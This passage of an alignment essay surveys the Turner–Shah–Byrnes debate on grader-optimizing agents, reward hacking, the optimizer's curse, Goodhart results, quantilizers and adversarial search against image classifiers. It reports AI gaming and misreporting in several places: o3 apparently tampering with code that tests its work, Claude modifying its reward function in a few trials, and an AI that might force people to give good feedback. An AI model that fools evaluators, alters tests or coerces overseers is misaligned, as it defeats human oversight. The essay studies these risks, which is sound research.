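Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the argument about evaluation-child was important and correct, but he rejected the conclusion that people should give up on such designs. He argued that a useful AI has to produce plans far better than chance, so something must select them very strongly. If the selection aims at slightly the wrong thing, the outcome will be bad however the AI thinks. The error could be a plan that tricks the evaluator, if the agent wants high evaluations, or values that differ from the ones its makers intended, if the agent has values of its own. Shah's example of the second case is an "almost-value-child" who values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

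Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. He said an AI with Shah's present values would do about as well as one with the values Shah would hold after ideal reflection. Shah had never claimed otherwise, but he was worried about training that goes wrong in a particular way. For example, a developer might reward an AI for making diamonds and happen to reinforce the thought that this will make pretty, transparent rocks. The AI might then want pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner had said that an agent's values "are the things which optimize hard", and Shah thought the wrong values would be dangerous for exactly that reason.

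The quartz is an endorsed replacement because the AI can tell quartz from diamond but gives the difference no weight. The AI also plans the way value-child does, so Turner's distinction between the two boys does not rule out this kind of replacement.

Shah was equally unconvinced that considering only two or three plans makes an agent safe, since something had to pick those few out of all the possible ones. If they closely resembled plans that people or AIs had tried before, everybody would know roughly how they would turn out. Shah thought this would help for a while, but that people would eventually want very novel plans.

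Shah also described an AI that runs fleets of diamond factories and finds a way to save energy by allowing some impurities. At that scale, even a 0.001% saving is worth a lot, so the AI thinks hard about how impure a diamond can be and still count as a diamond. Shah asked how this differs from searching for errors in its own concept. A commenter on Turner's side answered that the AI's desire for diamonds would guide this thinking too. The AI might look for savings that left no doubt about whether the product was diamond, or accept 99.9% purity only after finding a way to commit to going no lower. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that it would end up tolerating roughly the impurity it had accepted when it first learned what diamonds were.

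The commenter and Shah nearly agreed. The commenter argued that both designs require developers to instil the right motive, and that an agent like evaluation-child also requires an evaluator nobody can fool. Shah thought both requirements came from the same difficulty of judging an AI's plans accurately. Developers who can do this already have their evaluator, and without that ability they will reward the wrong things and instil the wrong values. The commenter granted that it wasn't obvious which design was better, but still preferred value-child. Shah slightly preferred the evaluation-child design for some tasks, because people don't fully know what they want an AI to value, and an evaluator can at least favour plans that help them find out.

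Shah called his argument loose and pointed out its weak spot. Judging plans 80% well may be enough to give an AI decent values, while an evaluator under attack from a clever agent may have to be more than 99% reliable. If that is right, Turner's design has a real advantage, but only against inputs that fool the evaluator. The advantage also depends on someone being able to build an agent with this design. Turner proposes taking a pretrained model and rewarding it for collecting diamonds. Nate Soares objected that this would produce an unintelligent robot that steers toward diamonds.

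### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes suspected that Turner was opposed only to simple graders that nobody ever updates, that can't mark a plan down for being sketchy, and that face an extremely large range of options. Graders can be much richer than that. Byrnes imagined one that holds a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and rates a plan by a weighted average of the grades of the patterns it matches. It would work just as well with a few patterns removed, so the robustness Turner had found in a liking for candy is not unique to agents without graders.

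Byrnes also argued that Turner's picture looks free of conflict only because it leaves out the programmer. The programmer wants diamonds, but the AI pursues them according to its own concept of a diamond, which can differ from the programmer's. When it does, the programmer sees the AI exploiting a loophole, while the AI thinks it has found a great new way to make lots of diamonds.

After the two talked, Turner attributed the disagreement to his own unclear writing and amended his essay to say that grader-optimization means the grader's output is the main or only thing the agent optimizes. This answers the complaint about simple graders, because the criticism no longer applies to an agent that merely uses a grader. The amended essay still leaves out the programmer.

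In another exchange, someone made the similar point that, from a human's perspective, the agent is searching for places where its values differ from the human's. Turner asked whether a child who likes mocha is searching for differences from a parent who likes latte. The child clearly isn't, but the parent loses nothing when the child orders a mocha. Turner accepted that the situation is different when an AI wants paperclips and people want love, because the AI's favourite plans are then systematically bad for people. A caretaker that prefers robots to children is closer to the paperclip case, since the children need its time.

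### What Turner and Byrnes have said since

Even if agents like evaluation-child are as bad as Turner says, they matter only if training produces them. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022, Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those may be about pizza or diamonds rather than reward. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan. The argument therefore does not cover agents designed to choose plans by predicting how much reward each will bring.

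In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a brain-like AI whose motives come to approximate the future reward of each possible plan more and more accurately. He worries that these motives will fit the reward function too well, including its errors and edge cases. For instance, if human feedback counts toward the reward, the AI may force people to give it good feedback. This complicates his 2022 complaint about graders that nobody updates. Updating helps only if it brings the grader closer to what people want, and here it brings the AI's motives closer to a flawed reward function.

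In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner separates two behaviours that are both often called reward hacking. One is finding an unintended solution to a task, as when a model hardcodes the expected answers to a programming test. The other is pursuing reward itself, as when a model searches for whatever input most strongly activates its reward model. His earlier essays call this second kind of model a grader-optimizer. He thinks almost all the behaviour observed so far is of the first kind. When Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude, step by step, into modifying its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

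Still, he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He once argued that an agent would form other values before it learned what reward was, as people value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. He has withdrawn that argument because language models have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts they already have. Their training data also includes claims that smart AIs chase reward, and they may come to act that way. Since aligning models has turned out easier than he expected, making one prioritize reward would probably be easy too. He still predicts that this won't happen spontaneously in ordinary training.

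A commenter on the post thinks OpenAI's model o3 falls somewhere between Turner's two boys. It seems to want to "solve the task", and sometimes does strange new things that fit its own idea of solving it, which can include tampering with the code that tests its work. The commenter doubts that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but a model like this is already closer to wanting reward than to wanting what its user intended.

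None of this affects Turner's original distinction between the boys. In late 2024 he still thought shard theory was broadly correct, though he found that it fit chatbots less naturally than it fit agents that act in the world.

### An agent that distrusts its own concept

Turner expects a smart agent to avoid inputs that would fool it. In a comment that Turner quotes with approval, Vivek Hebbar suggested how such an agent might reason. Suppose the agent ultimately cares about an ideal standard, which its everyday judgement only approximates. It considers searching very widely and doing whatever it then judges best. Because it knows how its judgement works, it expects the search to turn up options that it would rate highly but that would be bad by the ideal standard, so it judges the plan to be poor. For the same reason, it would gladly exchange its judgement for a better approximation.

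People sometimes avoid situations in which they expect to behave badly. Turner imagines a man who is kind and considerate except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive toward his wife. If he knows this, he will stay away from the house while he is thinking clearly. The caretaker could similarly adopt a policy of checking for a back panel before doing anything else whenever an object seems more lovable than any child it has met.

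For an agent like this, an extremely high score is a reason for suspicion. Suppose, as an illustration, that it considers 10,000 plans and that 15 score above 95, of which ten are fooling inputs and five are sound. Two in three of these top plans are then fooling inputs, so checking them is clearly worthwhile. But if the agent believes there is only one fooling input among the 10,000, it will expect just one in six of its top plans to be bad and may not check them. The agent therefore has to know roughly how often its concept fails. It will know least about kinds of failure it has never met, which are the ones a search through novel options is likely to find.

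Gillen (2025), in *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, compares strange, extreme solutions to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training data but fails on new data. He thinks the remedies for overfitting would also help with these solutions. The usual test for overfitting is to try the model on data left out of training. For plans, the equivalent would be a second measure of success that the search didn't use. If a plan scores very well on the first measure but badly on the second, the agent should stop. The test works only if the agent doesn't start choosing plans to satisfy both measures.

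Self-knowledge is not enough, because an agent can be careful in pursuing any goal. Turner describes a man called Bill who wants only to believe that he has diamonds, and who studies neuroscience to delude himself better. Shah pointed out that Bill might be very cautious about this, and might want to make sure before putting electrodes in his brain that the person enjoying the belief afterwards would still be him. Bill would then distrust his own plans, but that would not get him any diamonds. Self-distrust protects the care target only if the agent wants to track the real target.

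An agent can lack that wish without noticing. The reader who disputed Byrnes's example of the moon lover and the paper circle argued that someone who already treats the paper as the moon will judge any proposed correction by that same standard. By that standard, caring about a distant rock they can't protect looks worse than caring about the paper, which they can. The reader's real-life example was bodybuilders who inject oil to make their muscles look bigger. Byrnes questioned whether bodybuilding is about muscle, since people have all kinds of motivations. Some of these bodybuilders may have exactly what they wanted, and self-distrust could help only any who have lost track of what they wanted.

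An agent's reluctance to search too widely might also wear off. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the possibility that when an AI has both desires about outcomes and motives such as honesty and helpfulness, the desires will override the motives in the long run. The reluctance could be overridden too if it is merely a habit, because it will sometimes make the agent miss a good plan. It should last longer if it follows from the agent's wish to get the real thing, as Turner and Hebbar suppose, because the desire about outcomes then supports it.

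### Why checking does not prevent an endorsed replacement

A caretaker that knowingly prefers a robot will learn nothing new by opening the back panel. To recognise its preference as a mistake, it would need some standard other than the preference itself. Hebbar's agent has one, but his example of an ideal standard is roughly what the agent would want after full reflection. Reflection might well favour the robot, since Oliver Habryka expects reflection to lead AIs away from existing people. Turner doesn't think people have such an ideal standard. He sees nothing behind a person's values except more of the same situational influences, so it is hard to say what an agent would be getting wrong if it still preferred robots after reflection.

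Foresight can help in one situation, when an agent already disapproves of what it would come to prefer. Turner expects value-child to guard his values as he grows smarter, because a later self who cared less about hard work would do less of it. A caretaker devoted to the children in its nursery might similarly predict that a month in the workshop would leave it preferring robots, and stay out. But if it already likes the idea of a child that is always delighted and never leaves home, it has no reason to stay out, and being hard to fool will help it build a better robot.

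## What selection does to an imperfect concept: the mathematics

We can use simple probability to work out how the caretaker's risk grows as it compares more designs. Let V be an option's true value, meaning how well it serves the care target. The care concept gives the option a score of V + X, where X is the concept's error. A reacting agent takes one option at random, so if the errors average zero, the error in what it gets is also zero on average. A searching agent scores many options and takes the one with the highest score. It sees only the total, so it selects for both high true value and high error.

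The same sum can describe an endorsed replacement, where V is the option's value to the children and X is everything else the caretaker likes about it. The arithmetic doesn't change, but the caretaker doesn't want to correct for X.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three investments that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that investment will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 investments, the average disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on LessWrong.

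The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also simulated this case, but an error made the curse look too mild, and they replaced the figures in a 2007 correction to the original paper. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published, and the analyst picks the best investment 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best investment 98% of the time.

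Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what the analyst expected beforehand, which pulls high estimates down. If all the estimates are equally unreliable and the analyst expected the same of every option, this lowers expectations without changing which option comes top. The ranking can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on the essay imagined ten boxes of coins, one with an accurate label of 50 and nine with labels that could be wrong by almost 20. The highest label among the nine is 60, but each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the better choice. A caretaker that followed Smith and Winkler's advice would discount a high score more for an unfamiliar kind of design than for a familiar one.

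Now suppose that the true values of the caretaker's designs are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the errors are independent of them and normally distributed with standard deviation s. A richer concept has a smaller s. The expected true value of the best of a million options follows in three steps.

1. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.86 × √(1 + s²).
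2. On average, true value makes up a share 1/(1 + s²) of any score, and error makes up the rest.
3. Multiplying the two gives an expected true value of 4.86/√(1 + s²).

If s is 1, the errors vary as much as the true values do, and the winner scores about 6.88, of which half, 3.44, is true value. If s is 0.1, the winner scores 4.89, of which 4.84 is true value. A reacting agent gets zero on average in both cases.

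Search never hurts under these assumptions. Even with the poor concept, comparing 100 options yields an expected true value of 1.77, and comparing a million nearly doubles that. A richer concept also helps. Someone who thinks a good enough concept of a child makes an AI safe could reasonably have errors like these in mind.

### Rare fooling inputs

The normal distribution makes very large errors almost impossible, but real concepts may produce them more often. Suppose one option in 100,000 is a fooling input that scores 10 but has a true value of zero. Even with the poor concept, the chance that any of a million genuine options scores 10 or more is less than one in a million. So if a search of this size includes a fooling input, it will almost certainly select one.

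A caretaker that meets 100 options has a 0.1% chance of seeing one. A caretaker that searches a million will find about ten, and has only one chance in 22,000 of finding none. If its developers then make the concept 100 times better, so that only one option in ten million fools it, the chance of choosing a fooling input in a search of a million falls to about 10%. A search 100 times larger brings it back to near certainty. With s equal to 1, the chances and the resulting average true values are:

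| Options compared | Chance of choosing a fooling input (1 in 100,000) | Average true value | Chance of choosing a fooling input (1 in 10 million) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 0.001% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2.5 | 0.1% | 2.7 |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 0.0 | 10% | 3.1 |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 0.0 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The risk of choosing a fooling input depends on the number of options searched times the rate of fooling inputs. While this product is well below 1, it roughly equals the risk, and by the time it reaches 10 the agent is almost certain to choose a fooling input. A concept with a fooling rate 100 times lower allows a search 100 times larger at the same risk. A better concept makes an agent safe only if the agent's search strength stops growing.

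The fooling inputs would barely affect an ordinary test of accuracy. They make up one in 100,000 inputs and add 0.001 to the concept's mean squared error, while the normal errors add 1 with the poor concept and 0.01 with the good one. A concept can therefore have a very small average error and still be unsafe to maximize, which matters for theorems that assume a small average error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper about choosing among a language model's answers, mentions a selection method that is provably optimal if the learned score is close to the true one in expected squared error.

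The example depends on fooling inputs outscoring every genuine option. If they scored 6 instead of 10, a search of a million options with the poor concept would usually not select them, because about eleven genuine options would score higher. But a superstimulus by definition outscores the real thing, so 10 is the more relevant case.

The caretaker in the example also draws its options at random, which a real designer wouldn't do. Someone who notices that bigger eyes raise the score will try even bigger ones, and may soon reach a design that random drawing would almost never produce. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran a directed search against a reward model, which is a program that developers train to score a language model's answers roughly as people would. After 1,000 rounds of changes, the search reached a text that the language model itself would have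 written about once in 10^582 attempts. Despite being so rare, the text wasn't much of a superstimulus, scoring only 2.24 against an average of 0.33 for the model's ordinary answers.

Directing a search can also make it safer. An agent that only varies designs it already knows may never come near a fooling input, however many variations it tries. An agent that distrusts very high scores could choose the highest-scoring option below 8, if it knew how highly fooling inputs score.

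### Errors with heavy tails

A fooling input that always scores exactly 10 is artificial. A more general approach is to consider how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large values are extremely rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but only uncommon in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of financial returns.

With normal errors and s equal to 1, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to combine a true value of 5 with an error of 5 than a true value of 0 with an error of 10. Two moderately unusual values are much more likely than one extremely unusual value, so a high score is good evidence of a high true value. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². A score of 100 could come from an average option with an error of 100, or from an exceptional option with a true value of 5 and an error of 95. The smaller error is only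 about 17% more common, but only one option in 3.5 million has a true value of 5 or more, so nearly all scores of 100 belong to unremarkable options.

Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of both results, assuming that error and true value are independent. Their proofs cover the expected true value of options that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected true value falls back to the average for all options. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit.

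They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is a strong word, since the searching agent does no worse on average than a reacting agent that picks at random. The search does harm only if high error brings something bad with it, as when the robot takes up time that the children needed.

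Heavy tails can also undermine a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model to score well on a reward model usually penalize it for departing from its original behaviour, hoping to keep it where the scores are reliable. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce something with an enormous score. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero. The proof doesn't assume independence, but it shows only that such behaviour is possible. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase the score and the penalty together.

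Kwa and colleagues also checked the scores that two openly available reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. Light tails are not enough to be reassuring, because other researchers have found that optimizing against reward models makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are not independent in practice.

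Kwa and colleagues give an example that shows how much independence matters. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The concept's scores are exact for very good and very bad options, but for options with a true value between −1 and 1 they include a normal error with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero for every option. Yet extreme scores come almost entirely from the middling options, because only those can have large errors. They give the limit of the winner's true value as zero. The limit is actually 1, since a very high score still favours the best of the middling options, but their point holds, because more search cannot raise the winner's true value past 1. A caretaker whose concept was accurate for delightful children and imprecise for ordinary ones would have this problem.

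Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when error and true value are correlated. Let both be normally distributed, with variance a for the true value, variance b for the error and covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the expected true value is approximately m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). When c = 0, this is the same discount as in the first worked example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which makes the expression always positive, so raising the threshold keeps raising the expected true value.

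Without that assumption, the answer can change sign. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point. The concept then responds most to whatever is least like the real thing, and stronger search does steadily more harm even though nothing is heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi reach a similar result with an example in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true value is smallest. As the threshold rises, the expected true value falls to its minimum. In their example it falls faster when the tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer.

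### Concepts that leave something out

A concept might also ignore some features completely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. If the robot's optimization converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest value. If one were any higher, the robot could still trade some of it for more of an attribute in its objective.

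One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and no attribute can fall below zero. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. If the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality, it ends with 7.07 for each of those and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1. In their own run, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls.

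A total of 14.1 is a loss but not a disaster. The theorem needs two further conditions for optimization to push the total below any given level. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough, which the floor at zero prevents here.

The theorem applies whether a concept leaves out forty attributes or only one, so it gives much less support for a richer concept than the normal model, in which every improvement in the concept improves the result. But in the theorem, the robot can lower any attribute without affecting the others. In real children, good attributes tend to occur together, and it would be hard to find a child who was healthy, curious and had many friends but was miserable. A designer who starts from nothing can separate these attributes, so the theorem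 better describes a caretaker that designs children than one that chooses among existing children.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the setup make the robot useful. If it can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain on its objective is a real gain for the person. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the objective to cover whatever currently matters most, provided the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for the person to keep up, and doesn't interfere with the updates.

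*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes an imperfect objective. The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the result of acting at random and the result of skilfully pursuing an unrelated goal. To keep the agent above that threshold, the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. D grows with the number of bits needed to single out one safe outcome, and p is the highest probability that a capable agent would be able to bring about any particular outcome. The bound is divided by p because developers need fallbacks in case the agent can't reach a given safe outcome. If the agent can reach a given outcome in only one environment in a million, developers would need to list about a million safe ones before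 they could expect it to reach one.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that the required number of bits is prohibitive, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that maintains a company's software. But the bound depends on the figures put into it. If the threshold is 0.5, skilful pursuit of an unrelated goal scores about one in a million, and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 9 billion bits, or a little over a gigabyte. Developers already train language models on far more text than that, although only some of it concerns what people value.

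The theorem's more serious limitation is that it treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others' values. Learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a very similar one, so the agent can't generalize, which is the main thing a rich concept should let it do. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a value, but the groups are still independent of each other. They argue that generalization is unlikely to help much, but their argument makes the simplifying assumption that the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them.

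### Searching less hard

In the table, with one fooling input per 100,000 options, average true value rises as the caretaker compares more options, peaks at about 7,000, and then collapses. A caretaker that stopped at the peak would get most of the benefit at little risk.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that this shape is typical of best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. Under fairly general conditions, as n grows, the expected true value either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows the true value to improve steadily.

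If there is only one peak, developers can look for it using a method from Khalaf and colleagues. The method requires a sample of answers with known true values as well as scores. In the worked example, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing a fooling input, so the developers would almost certainly see only improvement and allow far too large a search.

Marklund and colleagues have a more general result about limited search, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the uninformed policies are better than others, then however few bits developers can convey about what they want, there is some objective that, optimized to some limited degree, will do better than acting without any information. They prove that the right degree exists but don't provide a way to find it.

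Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the damage without locating the peak. MIRI announced her *quantilizer* in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and chooses at random from a top fraction set by its designers, such as the top 1%.

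In the worked example, fooling inputs make up one in 100,000 of the base distribution. All of them are in the top 1%, where they make up one in 1,000, so the quantilizer has a 0.1% chance of choosing one, whether it ranks a million options or a trillion. But with s equal to 1, the top 1% have an average true value of only 1.88, compared with 3.44 for the best of a million if there were no fooling inputs. Choosing from the top 0.01% raises the average to about 2.5 after allowing for fooling inputs, but it also raises the risk of choosing one to 10%.

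A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% is guaranteed to have an expected harm of at most 100 times that of the base distribution, whatever kinds of harm the score leaves out. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that you can't do better than quantilize if all you know about the true harm is that the base policy's expected harm is bounded, but that taking the best of N random actions is simpler and almost as good. The worked example supports this, since the best of 100 carries the same 0.1% risk and has an expected true value of 1.77. The top-1% quantilizer is therefore close to an agent that searches among only 100 options.

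This makes a quantilizer hard to use for ambitious tasks. If only one in a billion of the plans a person might come up with would cure a disease, a quantilizer that chose from the top 1% would almost never find one. Its designers could have it choose from the top billionth instead, but then its expected harm would only be guaranteed to be at most a billion times that of the base distribution.

The risks also add up over time. A caretaker that takes a 0.1% risk with each of 1,000 separate decisions has a 63% chance of choosing at least one fooling input. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming a form of independence between the harms those decisions cause.

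A quantilizer might also delegate its work to an agent that does maximize. MIRI argues that the quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That seems less reassuring if the base distribution is modeled on human behavior, since people often write optimizing software.

The guarantee depends above all on the base distribution being safe. *When to use quantilization* justifies relying on human behaviour by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible when the base distribution consists of things nursery staff do, but much less so when it consists of designs from the caretaker's workshop. If a tenth of those designs were robots that the caretaker preferred to any child, the top 1% could all be robots, and choosing at random among them would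 not help the children.

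## Experiments with images: typical faces and maximal faces

Researchers can fairly easily find the pictures that an image network scores highest, though nobody can yet measure how often an AI's concept of a child would misfire. They have run such searches for years, and in 2022 the searches became part of the argument about whether a well-learned concept is safe to maximize.

Katja Grace started the argument with *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, was answering the claim that human values are fragile, so that an AI with a slightly wrong copy of them would produce a worthless future. She pointed out that faces are fragile in the same way, because a face with no nose stops looking like a typical face. Yet networks that learn to produce faces include the nose, and the artificial faces she gave as examples look like photographs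 of real people. If a network can learn something as intricate as a face, perhaps it can learn values too.

Nate Soares replied that he would pay attention once the picture a network rates as most face-like looked human. He agreed that AIs can work out what a face is, but he thought that an AI asked for the most face-like thing possible would produce something that didn't look much like a person.

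### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Grace's faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from photographs. After training, the developers keep the generator and feed it new random numbers for each new face. Each result is a typical face, one that would fit in among the photographs.

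One participant in the discussion found Soares's request confused. They would have taken the same request from another machine-learning researcher to mean the generator's most probable face. Setting all the random numbers to zero, the middle of their range, produces that face, and it looks like a normal person. The participant guessed that Soares meant the picture that a recognizer, such as the discriminator, scores highest, and asked why that picture mattered when nobody uses face generators that way. Another participant answered that it matters for an AI that tries to get as much of something as possible. Someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one, which might be one word repeated over and over.

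The usual way to find a recognizer's highest-scoring picture is gradient ascent:

1. Start from any picture, or from random noise.
2. Calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the recognizer's score.
3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that helps.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

The recognizer represents the care concept, and gradient ascent searches for the image that scores highest on it. Even a small colour image, 224 pixels on each side, has 150,528 numbers that the search can adjust, so many tiny changes can add up to a very high score. Drawing a face from the generator is more like the situation of a reacting agent, which encounters typical things.

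Another reader defended Grace, saying she had claimed only that networks don't leave out anything important when they learn a complicated concept, not that recognizers could withstand this kind of search. The reader thought the record supported her. That seems a fair reading. Her faces are good evidence that a network can have a rich concept, which some people doubted before modern machine learning. But nobody made them by using the networks to search for whatever satisfies that concept best, so they are poor evidence about what happens when an agent does.

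### Turning up the recognizer

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, thought Soares had the wrong kind of system in mind. By 2022, many of the best image generators were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and make a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps. Spending more computing power on such a model makes its pictures more realistic rather than more extreme. Cannell argued that an AI could plan in the same way, generating realistic courses of events while a second network steered it toward good ones.

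Engineers call this steering "guidance". While the diffusion model removes noise from a picture, a classifier pushes the unfinished picture toward a label such as "face", with a strength the developers choose. In an idealized version, guidance multiplies the probability of each picture by the classifier's score raised to the power of that strength.

Suppose that, without guidance, a generator produces a certain noisy pattern once for every billion ordinary faces, and that the classifier scores the pattern twice as high as a face. Each unit of guidance strength then doubles the odds of getting the pattern rather than a face. At a strength of 10 the odds are about one in a million, at 30 the pattern is about as likely as a face, and at 40 it is about 1,100 times as likely. As guidance increases from zero without limit, the system goes from sampling typical pictures to maximizing the classifier's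 score.

Cannell's own side of the discussion supplied some evidence for this. Someone noted that turning up the guidance in a diffusion planner gives plans that score higher but are less and less realistic. When a critic said that a harder search against the discriminator would produce something horrifying, the reply was that people don't usually search that hard unless they want something horrifying. This is true of people who make pictures, since they need only a typical face, but it is less clearly true of people who want an AI to do something nobody has done before.

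Ege Erdil, a forecaster, argued that an AI that learned only which actions people would take might work much faster than people, but would repeat human mistakes and never think of a plan that no person would have thought of. Another critic proposed training a diffusion model on every kind of picture except faces, then using a classifier to guide it toward faces. The critic predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get, but nobody in the discussion ran the test. A planner asked for a new kind of cure would likewise have to produce something absent from its training data.

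Cannell replied that the planner needn't learn from human actions. It could learn from simulations of the world and then train further on its own results, which would gradually widen the range of plans it treats as typical. The developers would keep retraining the recognizer at the same time. This answers the complaint about ambition but gives up some safety. Typical options were safe because the recognizer had learned from options like them, so once the planner's range widens, safety depends on whether the retrained recognizer stays accurate on the new plans.

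Cannell also thought that a guided planner that went wrong would be like an image generator that was asked for a happy person and returned a perfectly realistic corpse, rather than a grotesque face. The generator would be working well, but the recognizer would be too weak to tell good from bad. So limiting the planner to realistic options removes fooling inputs that look like noise but keeps any that are realistic. These include the robot in the caretaker's workshop, since the caretaker can build it.

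### Ordinary and robust classifiers

Well before 2022, researchers had tried the search that Soares described, and for ordinary classifiers he was right about the result. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on image synthesis, traces one line of this work to Google's DeepDream, which produced pictures by running a classifier in reverse. Such methods need extra terms that reward a picture for resembling a natural one. Without such help, maximizing a class under an ordinary classifier makes imperceptible, meaningless changes, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022). If the search starts from a photograph of a dog, the classifier may end up labeling the image a face with very high confidence while a person still sees the dog.

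The result changes if developers train the classifier to resist small changes to its pictures. Ordinary training minimizes the average of L(x, y), the classifier's error on picture x with label y. Robust training minimizes the average *worst-case* error, where the worst case for each picture is the largest L(x + δ, y) for any change δ within a small fixed limit. For each training picture, the developers first search for the small change that misleads the classifier most, and then train it to get the changed picture right.

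Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used one of these classifiers to make pictures. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the photographs and drew a random starting picture from it. They then used gradient ascent to raise the class score, keeping the picture within a set distance of where it started. The random samples shown in the paper look like the intended animals and objects. They used the same method to turn horses into zebras and rough sketches into realistic animals.

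The classifier was only 45% accurate across 1,000 classes, well below ordinary classifiers of the same design, but its concept held up better under search. This matters for the idea that richness protects an agent, because richness includes accuracy. An agent's score on an ordinary recognition test is therefore a poor guide to what it would build. In this case the protection came from training against a search.

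The richness of the training task still mattered. Santurkar and colleagues ran into problems when they trained some robust classifiers only to tell horses from zebras. A classifier with such a simple task can rely on the background and learn little about the animals, and then raising its score doesn't produce a convincing zebra. They suggest training on larger and harder sets of pictures. Robust training makes it harder to raise the score without visibly changing the features the concept uses, but the concept must also use the right features.

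The pictures look better than their measurements suggest. One common measure, the Inception Score, is higher when a separate network classifies the pictures confidently. The robust classifier's pictures scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, the best generator of the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. A second measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. The robust classifier did much worse on this measure, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4.

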